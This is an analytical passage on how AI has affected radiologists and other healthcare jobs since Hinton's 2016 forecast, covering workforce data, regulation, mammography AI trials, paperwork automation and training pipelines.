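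The profession has grown since. The American College of Radiology (ACR) reports that the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3 per cent between 2014 and 2023. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* gives a smaller increase of 12 per cent between 2010 and 2022, to 38,306, which only just outpaced population growth. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, had more than 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016, and a 40-person AI team in the same department.

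Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives a lower figure of $520,000 and puts the increase since 2015 at 48 per cent. American consumer prices rose by about a third in that time, so most of that increase was probably inflation.

Employers still can't find enough radiologists. In May 2026 they were advertising 7,469 posts, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. Demand is only part of the reason. ACR found that the share of radiologists leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1 per cent in 2014 to 2.5 per cent in 2022, or roughly 540 extra departures a year. The company Marit Health also reports that the share of medical students applying to the specialty had dropped to 3.8 per cent by 2015, the lowest in 25 years and a year before Hinton spoke. If his advice put off even more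 students, it added to the shortage that people now cite as proof that he was wrong.

### Why radiologists kept their jobs

Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching.

If AI made reading five times as fast and everything else took as long as before, the same work would take about 71 per cent of the time (64 + 36/5). Hospitals would need 29 per cent fewer radiologists if the number of scans stayed the same, but 40 per cent more scans would keep all of them busy. Radiologists who only read scans have less protection, because keeping them all busy would take five times as many scans. A reader commenting on Mousa's article points out that many radiologists now work remotely, with almost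 no patient contact.

Doctors have also been ordering more scans. Marit Health cites a study of 167 American practices in which examinations grew by 31 per cent between early 2018 and early 2024. Some of that growth may have come from practices taking over others, but ACR reports that imaging grew faster than the number of radiologists. At the study's rate, the 40 per cent increase in the example would take seven or eight years.

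AI has sped up radiology less than its test results suggest. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,430 medical AI devices by the end of 2025, and 76 per cent of them were for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Most radiology products look for a single condition in one kind of image. Mousa reports that their accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital whose scans weren't in the training data.

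Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to check what the software flags. By 2010, American clinics used an earlier generation of software on about 74 per cent of mammograms, the X-rays that screen for breast cancer. In a study of 43 clinics, the seven that adopted it ordered 20 per cent more biopsies but did not find more cancer.

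Even very accurate software would face legal obstacles. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan to be read only if a licensed doctor makes the final interpretation, and some malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. The FDA has also refused to exempt radiology AI from its review before sale. One reason, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, is that a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell whether the software is right about a mammogram. But the payment rule doesn't stop one doctor from signing off many more scans a day.

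### Hinton's revisions

Hinton told Lohr by email in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. According to Stellar Moments, he said on Newsnight in January 2026 that the forecast had been too early by a factor of about two, or perhaps three. Multiplying his original five years by two or three moves the date from 2021 to somewhere between 2026 and 2031.

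Hinton went further on the Big Technology podcast that June, calling his forecast about radiologists "a bad prediction" (*He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, 2026). He said it was bad because healthcare is elastic, so faster reading leads to more scans, and because he didn't know what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the job on a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and took a job that consisted only of interpreting scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones. Asked whether there would be fewer radiologists than today, he said he didn't know for sure.

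Elastic demand is a weak explanation for the 31 per cent increase in scans. It requires AI to have made reading scans much cheaper, and the lower price to have led people to have more of them. But by one estimate only 48 per cent of radiologists were using AI at all in 2024, and reading is only part of the cost of a scan. If reading were a quarter of the cost and AI did all of it for free, the price would fall by 25 per cent. With the usual elasticity of 0.2 for medical care, people would then have about 6 per cent more scans. Ageing and unnecessary scans, both of which ACR mentions, are more likely causes of the increase.

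An older change in radiology supports Hinton better. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images in the 2000s, its radiologists became 27 per cent more productive with X-rays and 98 per cent more productive with CT scans within a year. Typical waits for X-ray results roughly halved as hospitals made the change. Between 2000 and 2008, Americans' use of imaging rose by 60 per cent per insured patient, and Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. The switch mainly cut waiting times rather than prices. Scanners also got faster in those years, so the switch from film can't explain the whole increase.

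Gans separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would take over image diagnosis, from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise but came too early. The advice also depended on what else radiologists do and who is liable for mistakes, which he knew much less about. In June 2026 Hinton said around a hundred systems for interpreting scans had federal approval, when the FDA had authorised more than a thousand AI devices for radiology. His forecasts about office work depend on the same kind of knowledge. His model for radiologists was a former student, and his example of a letter-writer is his niece.

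Gans also argues that the survival of radiologists' jobs should reassure other workers, because those jobs seemed clearly at risk. But American hospitals have not been free to try doing without radiologists, because payment depends on a licensed person's signature. Most office jobs have no such rule, which weakens his argument.

### What AI can read in 2026

AI has gone furthest in breast screening, partly because many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) cites two trials in which AI reduced human reading by 44 and 46 per cent with equivalent accuracy. A British trial of 700,000 women is now testing AI as the second reader at 30 sites, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026). AI would save less work in the United States, where usually only one radiologist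 reads each mammogram.

In September 2026 the German company Vara announced European certification for AI that can report a mammogram as normal without a radiologist looking at it. It may do this only for clearly normal images, and radiologists read the rest. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026) cites a study of 461,818 women in which screening with Vara's AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 with two human readers. Radiologists were still responsible for every mammogram in that study, so it doesn't show how well the AI does alone.

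AI is also becoming less narrow. The model in the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) can draft a report from a scan, earlier scans and the patient's details, whereas Mousa described products that each answered one question. General chatbots are less dependable. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, picked 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic, that they expected to mislead AI, and gave them to seven chatbots. Doctors passed only 21 per cent of the answers. Because the cases were chosen to be difficult, the result doesn't show how often chatbots fail on ordinary scans, and some of the models already have successors.

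All seven failed the same 11 cases, often by missing the same detail. This matters more for staffing, because it suggests a second AI may be a poor check on the first. Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that people and AI miss different things. If AI finds 95 per cent of the nodules in a lung scan and a radiologist finds 90 per cent, the radiologist will still catch some that the AI missed.

It is still uncertain how many radiologists hospitals will employ. Beger, Korchi and Agten each wrote a radiologist's job description for 2035. Korchi expects the profession to grow with the number of scans, while Beger, who works for the equipment maker GE HealthCare, expects it to shrink. Agten expects it to split into a few well-paid specialists, doctors who do hands-on procedures, and a large group who check AI's output for little more than a trainee's pay. All three expect AI to do much more of the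 routine reading, but they disagree about whether hospitals will use the time saved to provide more care or to cut costs. Some managers already favour cutting costs. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's public hospitals, said "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes and disputes his remark.

### Paperwork

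Hospitals and clinics also employ people to type up notes, assign billing codes, send claims to insurers, book appointments and answer the phone. Much of this is mundane intellectual labour, like the work Hinton's niece does answering complaint letters. Demand for most of it is inelastic, because making it cheaper doesn't increase the number of people who are ill.

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the doctor to correct and sign. In a randomized trial of 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, published in 2025, one AI scribe cut the time spent on each note by about 10 per cent, and a rival product made no clear difference. A doctor who writes notes for two hours a day would save about 12 minutes, hardly enough for another appointment. AI threatens people whose whole job is taking or typing notes more than it threatens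 doctors. Speech recognition was already reducing the work of medical transcriptionists before chatbots arrived.

Medical coders turn a doctor's note into the codes that determine what an insurer pays. AI can suggest codes, because the notes and the rules are both text, but people still deal with unclear notes and refused claims. If hospitals use AI to claim more and insurers use it to challenge more claims, automation could even create some work settling the extra disputes.

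In the June 2026 interview, Hinton said that demand for call-centre work is "not so elastic" and that AI will replace everyone who does it. His interviewer replied that when AI handles simple requests, such as resetting a password, staff can spend longer on difficult calls. But if simple calls take up 60 per cent of staff time and AI handles all of them, the remaining calls must become two and a half times as long to keep everyone employed. A clinic might want its nurses to spend more time with worried patients, but it has little reason to lengthen a call about changing an appointment.

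Medical secretaries and records technicians are among the 20% of occupations most exposed to AI, but employment figures show no collapse in health administration so far. Doctors' offices, where many secretaries work, added jobs in the year to October 2026. That total includes nurses and doctors, so the number of secretaries could still have fallen.

### Hands-on care

AI can help a nurse write notes or flag a worrying test result, but software can't wash a patient or insert a drip. Beger and colleagues similarly say that in radiology, AI can't physically perform an ultrasound scan or guide a needle.

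Robots would have to do the physical part of healthcare jobs. Some already carry supplies around hospitals, and TechRepublic reports that robots are taking on increasingly complex surgical tasks. But an operating theatre is a controlled space, and the patient lies still. A robot helping a frail person out of the bath would have to support them safely as they move, in a different bathroom each time. Hinton recommends plumbing as a career for similar reasons.

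Licensing adds some protection, because American states require nurses to hold a licence and a robot can't have one. Aides need far less formal training than nurses, so their protection comes less from the law and more from the physical difficulty of their job. In the near term, a care aide with a few weeks' training may be harder to replace than a radiologist who only reads scans, although Burleigh's headline was that even in healthcare only the "very skilled" would hold down a job.

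Radiologic technologists, who position patients in the scanner, could gain from AI if faster, cheaper readings lead to more scans. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 of these technologists, roughly 600 fewer than expected for a labour market of its size. Employers there made about one hire for every four advertisements over the past year. Jones runs training programmes at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and has an interest in promoting them, but the figures come from a labour-market data company.

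### Room for newcomers

Health care added 377,000 American jobs in the year to October 2026. The Dallas Fed estimated that at most about 140,000 young people were missing from occupations exposed to AI, so in numbers alone the industry could employ them all. It could not absorb mass unemployment, because at the same rate it would take more than 26 years to employ ten million people.

Healthcare jobs differ in whether young people shut out of office work would want them or could get them. The pay figures below for aides and nurses are Bureau of Labor Statistics medians for May 2024.

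| Job | Usual training | Typical yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Home health or personal care aide | Days to weeks | $34,900 |
| Radiologic technologist, Bay Area | 18 months at UCSF | $142,000 |
| Registered nurse | Two to four years | $93,600 |
| Radiologist | At least nine years after a first degree | $571,000 |

Most of the jobs that people can start quickly are badly paid. Home care, one of these, provided about a fifth of the year's new health jobs, but a graduate who had hoped to become an accountant might well prefer to keep looking for other work. Technologists earn much more after fairly short training, but the pay figure comes from the Bay Area, where wages and prices are high, so it is a poor guide to the rest of the country.

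Training places are also scarce. American nursing schools turn away tens of thousands of qualified applications a year, largely because they lack teachers and clinical placements. UCSF's 18-month programme is taking its first group this year, and UCSF pays the $15,000 cost of each trainee. The programme is open to existing employees, who may have started as medical assistants or in practice coordination. Coordinating a practice is partly office work, so AI could remove one of the jobs from which people now move up. Jones warns that AI "may be eliminating the way in" even though it hasn't eliminated the occupation.

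Trainee radiologists face a similar problem after they get a place, because they learn by reading routine scans. Wu (2026) points out in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that people can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to recognise the machine's mistakes. Hospitals may therefore have to keep giving trainees scans that AI could read, and pay for the extra time. Trainees also have to commit long before they can know what the job will be. Someone who started medical school in 2026 would qualify as a radiologist in about 2035, four years after the latest date implied by Hinton's revised forecast.
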